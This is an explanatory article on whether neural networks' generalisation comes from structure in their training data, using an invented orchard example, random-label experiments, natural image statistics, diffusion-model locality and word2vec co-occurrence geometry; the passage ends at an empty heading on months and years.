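# Whether neural networks' generalisation reflects structure already present in their training data

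## What does it mean to say that generalisation comes from the data?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It might take the pixel values of a photograph and output a category, or take a passage of text and output a translation or the next word. Engineers start with random parameters and run a training procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Image recognisers, translation services and chatbots are all trained this way.

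A neural network is useful only because it generalises, meaning it does well on inputs that were not in its training set. One explanation is that the regularities it relies on were already in the data, and that people put many of them there when they wrote, labelled or selected the examples. This explanation can be read as close to a truism or as a claim that these systems are severely limited in what they can ever do.

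An invented example helps distinguish the readings of this claim. A fruit grower wants a camera that can tell apples from pears. Over one summer she takes 1,200 photographs in her orchard, labels each "apple" or "pear", and trains a network on 1,000 of them.

### Training error and error on new data

During training, the network makes a guess for each photograph in a batch, and a formula called the loss function scores how far the guess is from the label. The training procedure works out which way to move each parameter to improve the score, moves it slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch. After enough rounds, the network gets nearly all the training photographs right.

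That is not yet what the grower wants. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard distinction between the empirical error of a classifier $h$ on a training sample $S$ and its true risk:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}, \qquad L_D(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[h(x)\neq y].$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is its label. The empirical error is the share of training photographs that $h$ gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that $h$ gets a new photograph wrong when it is drawn from the training distribution $D$, the probability distribution that the training photographs come from. The grower can calculate the empirical error but not the true risk, because she has no access to $D$. She therefore estimates the true risk from the 200 photographs she kept back as a test set. The estimate is sound only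 if the training and test photographs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Low training error is easy to achieve. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, describes a filing cabinet that stores every training photograph with its label. It makes no mistakes on the stored photographs but cannot label new ones. Countless rules between the cabinet and a useful rule also fit the training photographs but differ in how they label new ones.

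Many functions can fit the same training data, and a network's inductive bias determines which of them it learns. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the idea with curve-fitting. A polynomial with many terms can pass through a row of points on a straight line in infinitely many ways, most of which swing widely between the points. With an added penalty that grows with the power of $x$, the fit settles on the straight line, but the model can still produce the more complicated curves if the data require them. In neural networks, such preferences come from the architecture and the training procedure, often without anyone having designed them.

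The grower's pear trees happen to stand against a whitewashed wall, so "long fruit means pear" and "white background means pear" fit her photographs equally well. The wall rule is a shortcut, a regularity that works on the training distribution but is not the one she meant the network to learn. Real image models have the same weakness. She cannot detect the shortcut with her test set, because the wall is in those photographs too. More data diversity, meaning a greater variety of items, combinations and rules among the examples, would help. If she added a few dozen photographs of pears on a table, the wall rule would no longer fit all her examples.

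### When the test comes from somewhere else

Once the camera is used outside the orchard, its images no longer come from the same source as the training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Splitting the probability of an example into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, helps distinguish the kinds of shift. The first factor is how often an input occurs, and the second is how likely each label is for that input.

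| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs turn up, $p(x)$ | The right label for each input | The camera moves indoors, under lamps |
| Label shift | How common each label is, $p(y)$ | What the inputs under each label look like | Pears drop from half the crop to a tenth |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | Nothing need stay the same | A new owner files misshapen pears under "apple", since both go for juice |
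| New combinations | Which known features occur together | The features themselves, and the rule for combining them | Red pears appear, after training on red apples, green apples and green pears |

Names for these shifts vary across the field. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of tests for language-processing systems, calls a change in the right label "label shift". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it "concept shift", and the table follows Zhao. The taxonomy gives the example of "It doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara.

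New combinations are, strictly, a case of covariate shift, since the inputs change and the rule does not. Researchers treat them separately, as compositional generalisation, because every component was present in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a small example in which a model must turn commands into actions. Its training examples include "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left". The test command, "jump twice and turn left", uses only words and rules from training, but pairs them in a way that training left out.

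Zhao writes the risk on a new source $Q$ as the risk on the training source $P$ plus a further term, $R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$, and shows why the training data alone can never bound that term. Suppose some region of possible inputs has no chance of appearing in training but does appear later. Two labelling rules that give opposite labels inside that region and agree everywhere else produce exactly the same training data. Whatever a network does inside the region, it is wrong under at least one rule. Success there therefore depends on a further assumption about how the new source relates to the old.

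### Pretraining, embeddings and probes

Large models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a broad dataset. For a language model, this is a body of text called the corpus, on which it learns to predict what comes next. Later stages use smaller datasets to fit the model to particular tasks or ways of answering. A test can therefore be out-of-distribution for the later training but similar to much of the corpus. Anyone who reports generalisation to new data has to specify which training data they mean.

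Neural networks represent words and other inputs as lists of numbers called embeddings. The simplest kind, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed list, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". An algorithm computes these lists from counts of how often words appear near one another in a corpus (co-occurrence statistics). Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes such a list as a compressed record of which words appear near a given word. A modern language model also uses the surrounding text to recompute its numbers for each word, and these internal numbers are called activations.

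Researchers use probes to find out what a model's activations contain. A probe is a simple predictor, typically a weighted sum, trained to read some property from the activations. For example, researchers might give the model the names of a few thousand cities, fit the weights so that the sum comes out near each city's latitude, and then test the same weights on cities they had left out. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about latitude, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses.

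### Where the structure comes from

Structure in the data means any regularity that makes some examples informative about others. Some of it comes from the world and would exist whether or not anyone took photographs. Most pears are longer than they are wide, neighbouring points on a fruit reflect similar amounts of light, and brightness changes sharply at the fruit's edge. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, emphasise "worldly" regularities of this sort. They note that one can imagine collections of pixels without them, but such a picture would look like noise to a human eye.

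Other regularities come from the way people describe and categorise things. The grower's use of two bins instead of five is a human convention, as is the British division of apples into cookers and eaters. This source matters more in text, because a text corpus consists entirely of descriptions. These reflect what people found worth saying, the words available in their language, and the headings used in their reference books.

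Some of the structure in the data also comes from how people gathered the examples. The white wall is one case, and the habit of putting the subject in the middle of the frame is another. Similarly, paid annotators who are asked to write a sentence that contradicts another tend to use words like "not", which reveal the answer.

Sterkenburg and colleagues draw a related distinction between two explanations of why networks might succeed by preferring simple patterns. The world may be simple or, more modestly, the data may be simple because of how people classify, collect and collate them. They find such a general claim about the world hard to believe, but leave the modest version open. The modest version can be divided further, because regularities that come from collection and classification fail under different conditions. A regularity that comes from collection can disappear as soon as someone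 else takes the photographs. One that comes from classification lasts as long as the people who label the test data share the categories, though regularities in the world tend to last longer than either.

In practice, the structure in a dataset comes from several sources at once. A corpus contains a sentence placing Lyon in France partly because of geography, partly because people customarily locate towns by country, and partly because of which web pages the corpus builders kept. To separate these sources, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed, for instance by photographing the same fruit somewhere else or relabelling the same photographs under a different scheme.

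### Three claims that go under one name

The *minimal claim* is that networks generalise only where the data has structure that suits them. The need for structure is a matter of logic. If the grower had tossed a coin for each label, no photograph would carry information about another's label, and no method could beat chance on new ones. The claim that the structure must also suit the network is empirical. If she instead labelled each photograph by whether its number of dark pixels was odd or even, the rule would be exact, but darkening one pixel would flip the label, so two photographs that look alike would reveal almost nothing about each other's labels. On Batterman and Woodward's account, generalisation depends on a fit between the regularities in the data and the kind of function that networks favour. Experiments would support the claim if they held the network fixed, removed or altered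 the structure, and found that generalisation disappeared or changed accordingly. A network that did equally well on every kind of regularity would count against it.

The *mirroring claim* is that models internally represent mainly the statistical structure of their training data. In the orchard network, the activations for pears and white walls might be similar merely because the two often appeared in the same photographs. The rival view is that a model trained on enough text comes to represent what the text is about, including places and times. Barenholtz explains how a probe could succeed even if the rival view were false. Towns in the same region are described with similar words for language, culture and weather, so a model that tracks vocabulary will give them similar activations.

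The mirroring claim is stronger if researchers can predict a model's internal arrangement from co-occurrence statistics alone, or if probes do as well on static word embeddings as on the full model. It is weaker if probes recover information that word counts don't contain, and weaker still if altering that information inside the model changes its answers to match. The two views are closer than the dispute suggests, though, because text about the world reflects some of the world's structure, so an accurate record of the text may also represent the world reasonably well.

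The *ceiling claim* is that models cannot perform well beyond what their training data covers or describes. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contains examples similar to those in a test. Evidence would support the claim if accuracy followed coverage closely, after adjusting for item difficulty, and fell towards chance where the data had no similar examples. Good performance on inputs verified to be unlike any in the data would count against it, as would a correct result that nobody had written down.

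This claim is hard to test, mainly because of the word "similar". A pear on a kitchen table resembles the orchard photographs in shape but differs from them in lighting. Defenders of the claim who choose the measure of similarity after seeing the result can always find one by which the training data covers the test case, so the measure has to be chosen first. Testing is also difficult because developers of large language models often keep their training data private, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* has a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume training and test data differ.

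Zhao's argument about unseen regions rules out only a guarantee that would hold under every possible labelling rule, so it doesn't prove the ceiling claim. The grower faces just one rule, and a network whose inductive bias happens to suit that rule can be right even where it has no training examples.

### The orchard with numbers

Let $e$ be a fruit's height divided by its width. In the grower's photographs, $e$ is between 0.8 and 1.0 for the apples and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the pears. Suppose training leaves the network with a rule equivalent to "pear if $e > 1.15$".

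The minimal claim holds here. The rule works on the 200 test photographs because shape and label are correlated in the data. If coin tosses had decided the labels, the same network might have memorised all thousand of them, but it would still have scored about 50% on the test set.

The network is next given photographs of a long, narrow variety of pear with $e = 2.0$, taken in a kitchen at night with a flash. No training photograph was taken indoors or with a flash, and none shows a fruit with $e$ above 1.6, so the new photographs fall outside the coverage of the training data even on $e$, the only measure that matters to the rule. The network correctly classifies them all as pears. The ceiling claim is therefore false of this network, while the minimal claim is still true. Because the ceiling claim contains the word "cannot", one such case is enough to refute it in its strict form. How often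 real networks do the same is an empirical question.

If the network had learned the wall rule instead, it would have scored just as well in the orchard but failed badly in the kitchen. The shape rule also fails on some Asian pears, which are as round as apples, with $e$ near 0.95. The network will label them "apple" with no sign of a problem, and the grower could not have predicted this from her photographs.

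## Why can the network alone not explain generalisation?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on standard image collections with random labels, like the grower's coin-toss labels. At the time, researchers usually attributed generalisation to the type of network or to engineers' techniques for discouraging overcomplicated solutions.

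### The random-label experiment

CIFAR10, the smaller of the two collections, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained each network once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the architecture, its size and the training settings the same.

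| Network and images | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

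Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and treat every position alike. A multilayer perceptron instead connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but scored at chance on new images, which is 10% for CIFAR10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. The networks tested on CIFAR10 could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised, so the networks were evidently learning whatever signal remained and memorising the rest.

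These results were a problem for explanations based on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of networks can fit. Classical learning theory limits the gap between training error and true risk by a term that grows with capacity, so a network that generalises well ought to have a limited capacity. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, almost describes the experiment:

$$\operatorname{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\,\right].$$

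Each $\sigma_i$ is a coin toss worth $+1$ or $-1$. For each sequence of tosses, the formula takes the function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose outputs agree best with it, then averages that agreement over all possible sequences. A class that can match any sequence scores 1, the maximum, and the theory then allows any error. Zhang and colleagues' networks come close to this maximum. The measure also does not depend on the true labels, so it has the same value for the Inception network that scored 85.75% as for the one that scored 9.78%. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 version of the paper, turns this into a test for any proposed explanation. A quantity that is the same on natural and randomised data cannot explain why networks generalise on only one of them.

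Regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, helps networks generalise but accounts for only a small part of their test accuracy. With two such techniques switched on, small Inception's test accuracy on true labels rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than small Inception's roughly 1.65 million parameters.

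The same table also shows that the data alone cannot explain generalisation. The perceptron and small Inception were trained on the same images with the same true labels, and both reached 100% training accuracy, so the 33-percentage-point difference in their test accuracies has to come from the networks.

### No free lunch with two unseen points

Random labels are one instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, no learning method does better on them than any other. In a small example, the possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the training data, 00 has the label 0 and 01 has the label 1. That leaves four ways to label the unseen inputs, 10 and 11.

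| Learner's rule, with its answers for 10 and 11 | Truth 0, 0 | Truth 0, 1 | Truth 1, 0 | Truth 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the second digit: 0, 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy it only if the first digit is 0, otherwise reverse it: 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorise, and answer 0 to anything new: 0, 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

No other rule would do better on average, because each unseen input has the label 1 in exactly two of the four labellings. Any answer is therefore right in half of them.

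The result depends on the four labellings being equally likely, which means assuming that the training examples carry no information about the rest. Suppose instead that the labelling 0, 1 has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The first learner now averages 80%, the memoriser stays at 50%, and the second learner falls to 20%. The learners are the same as before, but the first now does better than the memoriser because its preference fits the new probabilities, while the second does worse because its preference goes against them.

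### What is special about photographs

Classical theory assumes almost nothing about the distribution the examples come from, so its guarantees have to cover the worst case. Batterman and Woodward think this is why it failed to predict the success of neural networks. Real photographs come from a very restricted set of distributions. Batterman and Woodward's main evidence comes from measurements that predate modern deep learning.

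In *Statistics of natural images* (1994), the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek analysed photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in Hacklebarney State Park, New Jersey. Each image was 256 pixels square, and they worked with the logarithm of each pixel's brightness. They first calculated the power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation at each spatial frequency $k$. Low frequencies correspond to broad gradations of light and high ones to fine detail. The spectrum followed a power law:

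$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta \approx 0.19.$$

Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency. Images made of independent random pixels would have a flat spectrum.

They then averaged the pixels in blocks, from two by two up to 32 by 32, and rescaled the results to the same overall variance. The distribution of contrasts kept the same shape at every block size, whereas averaging independent pixels would have pushed it towards a bell curve. This property, known as scaling, is robust. When Ruderman later reduced every image to pure black and white, $\eta$ moved only from 0.19 to 0.20.

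Ruderman traced scaling to the fact that the world contains cohesive objects. His model drops cardboard shapes at random places on a plane, each painted a random grey, with later shapes covering earlier ones. Consider two points a distance $x$ apart, and let $p_2$ be the probability that a dropped shape covers both and $p_1$ the probability that it covers exactly one. The most recent shape to touch either point decides whether they now belong to the same object, so

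$$P_{\text{same}}(x) = \frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}.$$

For two close points, $p_2$ might be 0.03 and $p_1$ 0.01, which gives a 75% chance, $P_{\text{same}}$, that they share an object. For points further apart, with $p_2$ at 0.01 and $p_1$ at 0.05, the chance drops to 17%. Pixels on the same object have similar brightness and pixels on different objects are unrelated, so the correlation between two pixels is proportional to $P_{\text{same}}$. If the apparent sizes of objects follow a power law, the correlations do too.

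Batterman and Woodward also cite a more recent study by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who found such power-law correlations in image training sets, including CIFAR10 and a set of handwritten digits. Random data with no correlations looked quite different.

Scaling alone can't explain generalisation, because pictures of cats and pictures of dogs both have it. Batterman and Woodward accept this, and argue that networks must also pick up correlations among three or more pixels. In the handwritten digits, correlations among three pixels begin to separate sevens from fours. There is less evidence that networks use such correlations, and it comes largely from Maria Refinetti and colleagues, who trained networks on imitations of CIFAR10 that matched the real images first in their means and pairwise correlations, and then in progressively higher-order correlations. Their results suggest that networks learn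 the simpler statistics first, though Batterman and Woodward call these results somewhat preliminary.

### The case for a preference built into the network

Wilson argues that the random-label result requires no new theory, and that capacity measures fail to explain generalisation because they count everything a network could fit, regardless of which solutions it favours. A polynomial with a penalty on its higher powers has the same soft preference for simple solutions as a neural network, and it can also fit pure noise. Wilson also reproduces the noisy-label results on CIFAR10 with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to neural networks.

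There is a long-standing bound that takes preferences into account. Before seeing any data, give each possible function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $L_S$ is the error on $n$ training examples and $L_D$ is the true risk. A natural choice is $P(h)=2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $h$. Functions with short descriptions then get better guarantees.

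As an invented example, suppose a network fits all 50,000 true labels in CIFAR10 and compresses to 10,000 bits. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound limits its true error to 26%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes will almost never compress below about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. The bound is then 107%, which guarantees nothing. For a real model with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR10 error.

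The bound passes the test that capacity measures failed, but it does so because the compressed size of the trained network depends on the labels. The preference for short descriptions is the same whichever labels the network is trained on, but only the true labels have a short description.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that a network's preference for simple functions is built in. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings each. A single artificial neuron illustrates this. Suppose it outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1 and each of the three parameters is $+1$ or $-1$. Four of the eight possible settings give a constant output, but only two of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs are constant. Choosing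 parameters at random is therefore four times as likely to produce one of these simplest functions as choosing a function at random.

On this account, the training procedure matters less than one might think. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting that fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

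### Simple in the same sense

A built-in preference for simplicity does not explain why simple solutions should be right. By the no-free-lunch argument, such a preference gives no advantage on average over all possible labellings, so if it helps on some, it must hurt on others. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, writing that a simplicity bias may improve generalisation on structured data but "will likely have the opposite effect for more random data". Wilson doesn't really disagree, and argues that a single model can succeed on many problems because both networks and real-world data tend towards low complexity.

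"Simple" has to mean the same thing on both sides, though. The odd-or-even rule for dark pixels is very simple when measured by program length, since it takes one line of code, but it is as far from smooth as a rule can be. If a network arrived at that rule, the bound above would give it an excellent guarantee, but a network that prefers smooth functions is unlikely to find it.

Batterman and Woodward suggest that smoothness is the relevant sense for images. Standard training tends to select functions whose outputs change gradually, and brightness in a photograph usually changes gradually from one pixel to the next. They infer that networks should do worse on data without this property, and cite Teney and colleagues' *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) as finding this.

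A network's preference for simplicity therefore helps it generalise only when the data are simple in the same sense. The preference still explains part of generalisation, as the gap between the perceptron and small Inception shows, though data diversity matters more than architecture in some controlled experiments.

### Removing the similarity between sentences

Researchers can separate the effects of the network and the data by removing the resemblance between inputs while keeping the learning rule and labels the same. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) did this with an associative memory, a much simpler system than a deep network. It stores pairs of binary patterns directly, without gradual training. Given one half of a pair, it settles into a stored pattern for the other half.

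Their data were 22,491 short requests of the kind people make to a virtual assistant, sorted into 150 intents such as setting an alarm or asking for a bank balance. An encoder turned each request into 128 binary digits, giving similar codes to requests that shared words or parts of words. For the ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what depends on it, the researchers replaced this encoder with a text-blind one, which gave every distinct request an arbitrary code. The codes for two requests to set an alarm were therefore no more alike than the codes for any other two requests. They tested the memory on stored requests and on requests they had held back.

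| Encoding | Correct on stored requests | Correct on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted frequencies of words and letter sequences | 70% | 58% |
| Plain word counts | 75% | 65% |
| Text-blind | 35% | 0.8% |

Chance is 0.67%, so generalisation vanished entirely. Memorisation fell by half, so Agliari and colleagues are too generous in describing it as preserved. Still, 35% is about fifty times chance, and the memory was clearly storing something, but it had no basis left for treating a new request like an old one. Plain word counts did slightly better than the more elaborate encoding, which suggests that generalisation had depended mostly on shared vocabulary.

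The experiment also makes it harder to separate the data's contribution from the network's. After the change, the requests still resembled one another, but the system could no longer use that resemblance. Structure in the data helps only if the encoding preserves it. In this memory, the encoding is a separate component that the researchers could replace. A deep network learns its encoding during training, so the result applies to deep networks only by analogy.

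### Where does locality in image generators come from?

The same question has divided researchers who study diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. These models learn to predict original pictures from copies with random noise added. To generate a picture, a model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

In theory this should produce only copies. For a finite training set, mathematicians can write down the best possible denoiser exactly. Given a noisy image $x$ at noise level $t$, it returns a weighted average of the training images $x_0^i$:

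$$\hat{f}(x,t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_0^i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0^i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is the factor that scales down the clean image, and the weights add up to 1. If two training images are at squared distances of 4 and 6 from $x$, their weights are about 52% and 48% when the noise variance is 10. When the variance is 0.1, the nearer image gets more than 99.99% of the weight. As the noise disappears, the ideal denoiser's output approaches a single training image. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of this ideal in some helpful way.

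Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the shortfall to architecture. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output with it (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli derived the ideal denoiser under both constraints. It matches each patch separately against patches from anywhere in the training images, so it assembles new images as mosaics of training patches. This denoiser closely predicted the outputs of trained convolutional models, with a median $r^2$ between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match.

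*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the network's design causes locality. Lukoianov and colleagues point out that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size from a trained network, because their theory doesn't predict it. Transformers also generate new images without built-in locality, and in the usual convolutional design each output pixel can in principle draw on the whole picture.

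Their alternative starts from the Wiener filter, which is the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels. It breaks an image into principal components, the patterns in which pixels across the dataset tend to vary together, and multiplies each component by

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the component's variance in the data. (The full filter also corrects for the fading.) With a noise variance of 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. In varied collections of photographs the strong components are broad and smooth, and the resulting filter makes each pixel depend mainly on its neighbours. No architecture enters into the calculation.

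Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks follow the filter even where it isn't local. On CIFAR10, the networks' sensitivity was local. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, an output pixel in one eye also depended on pixels in the other. They then edited the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, to create new correlations between distant pixels. Networks trained on the edited images developed the corresponding non-local patterns. This experiment is their most persuasive evidence because it changes the data but not the architecture. Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, cite a related finding from earlier research that diffusion models with different designs tend to produce similar images if they share training data.

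But the data can't account for everything. The ideal denoiser uses the same training images as the network, yet it copies them. Pixel correlations explain which pattern of sensitivity a network acquires, but something about the network has to explain why it stops there instead of memorising the images. Lukoianov and colleagues note that at low noise, large regions of possible inputs contain no training examples. The network's output in those regions depends on its inductive bias. Lukoianov and colleagues' best model also keeps Kamb and Ganguli's patch-matching method and replaces only the measured patches with ones calculated from the data. In their revised abstract, the architecture still has a role, mainly to capture the locality already present in the data.

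Supporters of the architectural account have since extended it to discrete diffusion, in which the model works with symbols instead of continuous brightness values. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a theory from locality and equivariance for models trained with noise that swaps symbols at random. Those two properties are not enough for models trained with noise that blanks symbols out, so the paper adds further assumptions about the architecture and the training procedure.

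## How do word statistics become geometry inside a model?

Researchers repeatedly find that language models' activations for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, and that their activations for historical years lie along a smooth curve. Nobody designed these shapes, which a mathematical theory now explains through correlations between words. Similarly, correlations between pixels explain much of what image generators learn. The theory of word correlations is the most precise support for the claim that generalisation mirrors structure in the training data.

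The theory builds on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954. The hypothesis is that one can learn how words are related in meaning by recording which words occur near one another.

### From counts to vectors

The first step is to count how often each pair of words appears close together in a corpus. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Their vocabulary was the 25,000 most frequent words. Dividing each count by the total gives the co-occurrence probability $P_{ij}$ of words $i$ and $j$.

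A common word like "the" co-occurs with almost everything, so this probability mostly reflects how frequent the two words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for frequency by comparing $P_{ij}$ with the value expected if the words were unrelated, which is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

If "ski" and "December" co-occur three times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that co-occur less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

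The word-embedding algorithm word2vec, published in 2013, gives each word a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long. It adjusts the vectors so that words that co-occur have a high dot product (the result of multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the products) and randomly paired words have a low one. The algorithm never calculates PMI, but Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the vectors could be as long as necessary, the best solution would make every dot product equal to the PMI, apart from adjustments for how the algorithm samples words. Real vectors are much shorter, so they can only approximate the PMI table.

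For a decade, it was unclear which approximation of pointwise mutual information (PMI) word2vec learns. The obvious candidate, the one with the smallest squared error, solves only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies (such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"), whereas word2vec solves 68.0%. The least-squares approximation does poorly because PMI falls to minus infinity for pairs of words that never co-occur, and it uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs.

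Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the problem for a close approximation of word2vec. They showed that training fits the dot products to a normalised co-occurrence matrix,

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This is close to the PMI for most pairs but always stays between $-2$ and $2$. For "ski" and "December" it is exactly 1.

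The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its pattern when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in scale. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the patterns that account for most of the matrix. If $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, then a model with $d$ numbers per word learns

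$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right).$$

Anyone with the counts can therefore calculate the embeddings without training a model. Karkada and colleagues calculated vectors this way, and the vectors solved 66.3% of the analogies, nearly as many as word2vec. The three leading patterns in Wikipedia corresponded to biography, government and geography.

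### Four seasons at the corners of a square

A small invented example shows where a circle could come from. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. With the seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

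Each row of the matrix is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Kind of wave | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Constant | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | One cycle a year | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | One cycle a year, a season later | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
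| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Two cycles a year | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) checks the second line of the table. The top row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the next gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the remaining two give −0.9 and 0. The result is 0.9 times the original list.

The constant wave gives every season the same coordinate, so it says nothing about how they differ. Centring, which means subtracting the average of the four vectors from each, removes it. The two waves with eigenvalue 0.9 come next. Scaling each to length 1 divides its entries by $\sqrt2$, and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.9}$ then gives coordinates of about 0.67:

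- winter (0.67, 0)
- spring (0, 0.67)
- summer (−0.67, 0)
- autumn (0, −0.67)

These are the corners of a square, in calendar order, rather than a stretched diamond, because the two eigenvalues are equal. The last wave adds a smaller third coordinate, 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle.

### Months, years and states

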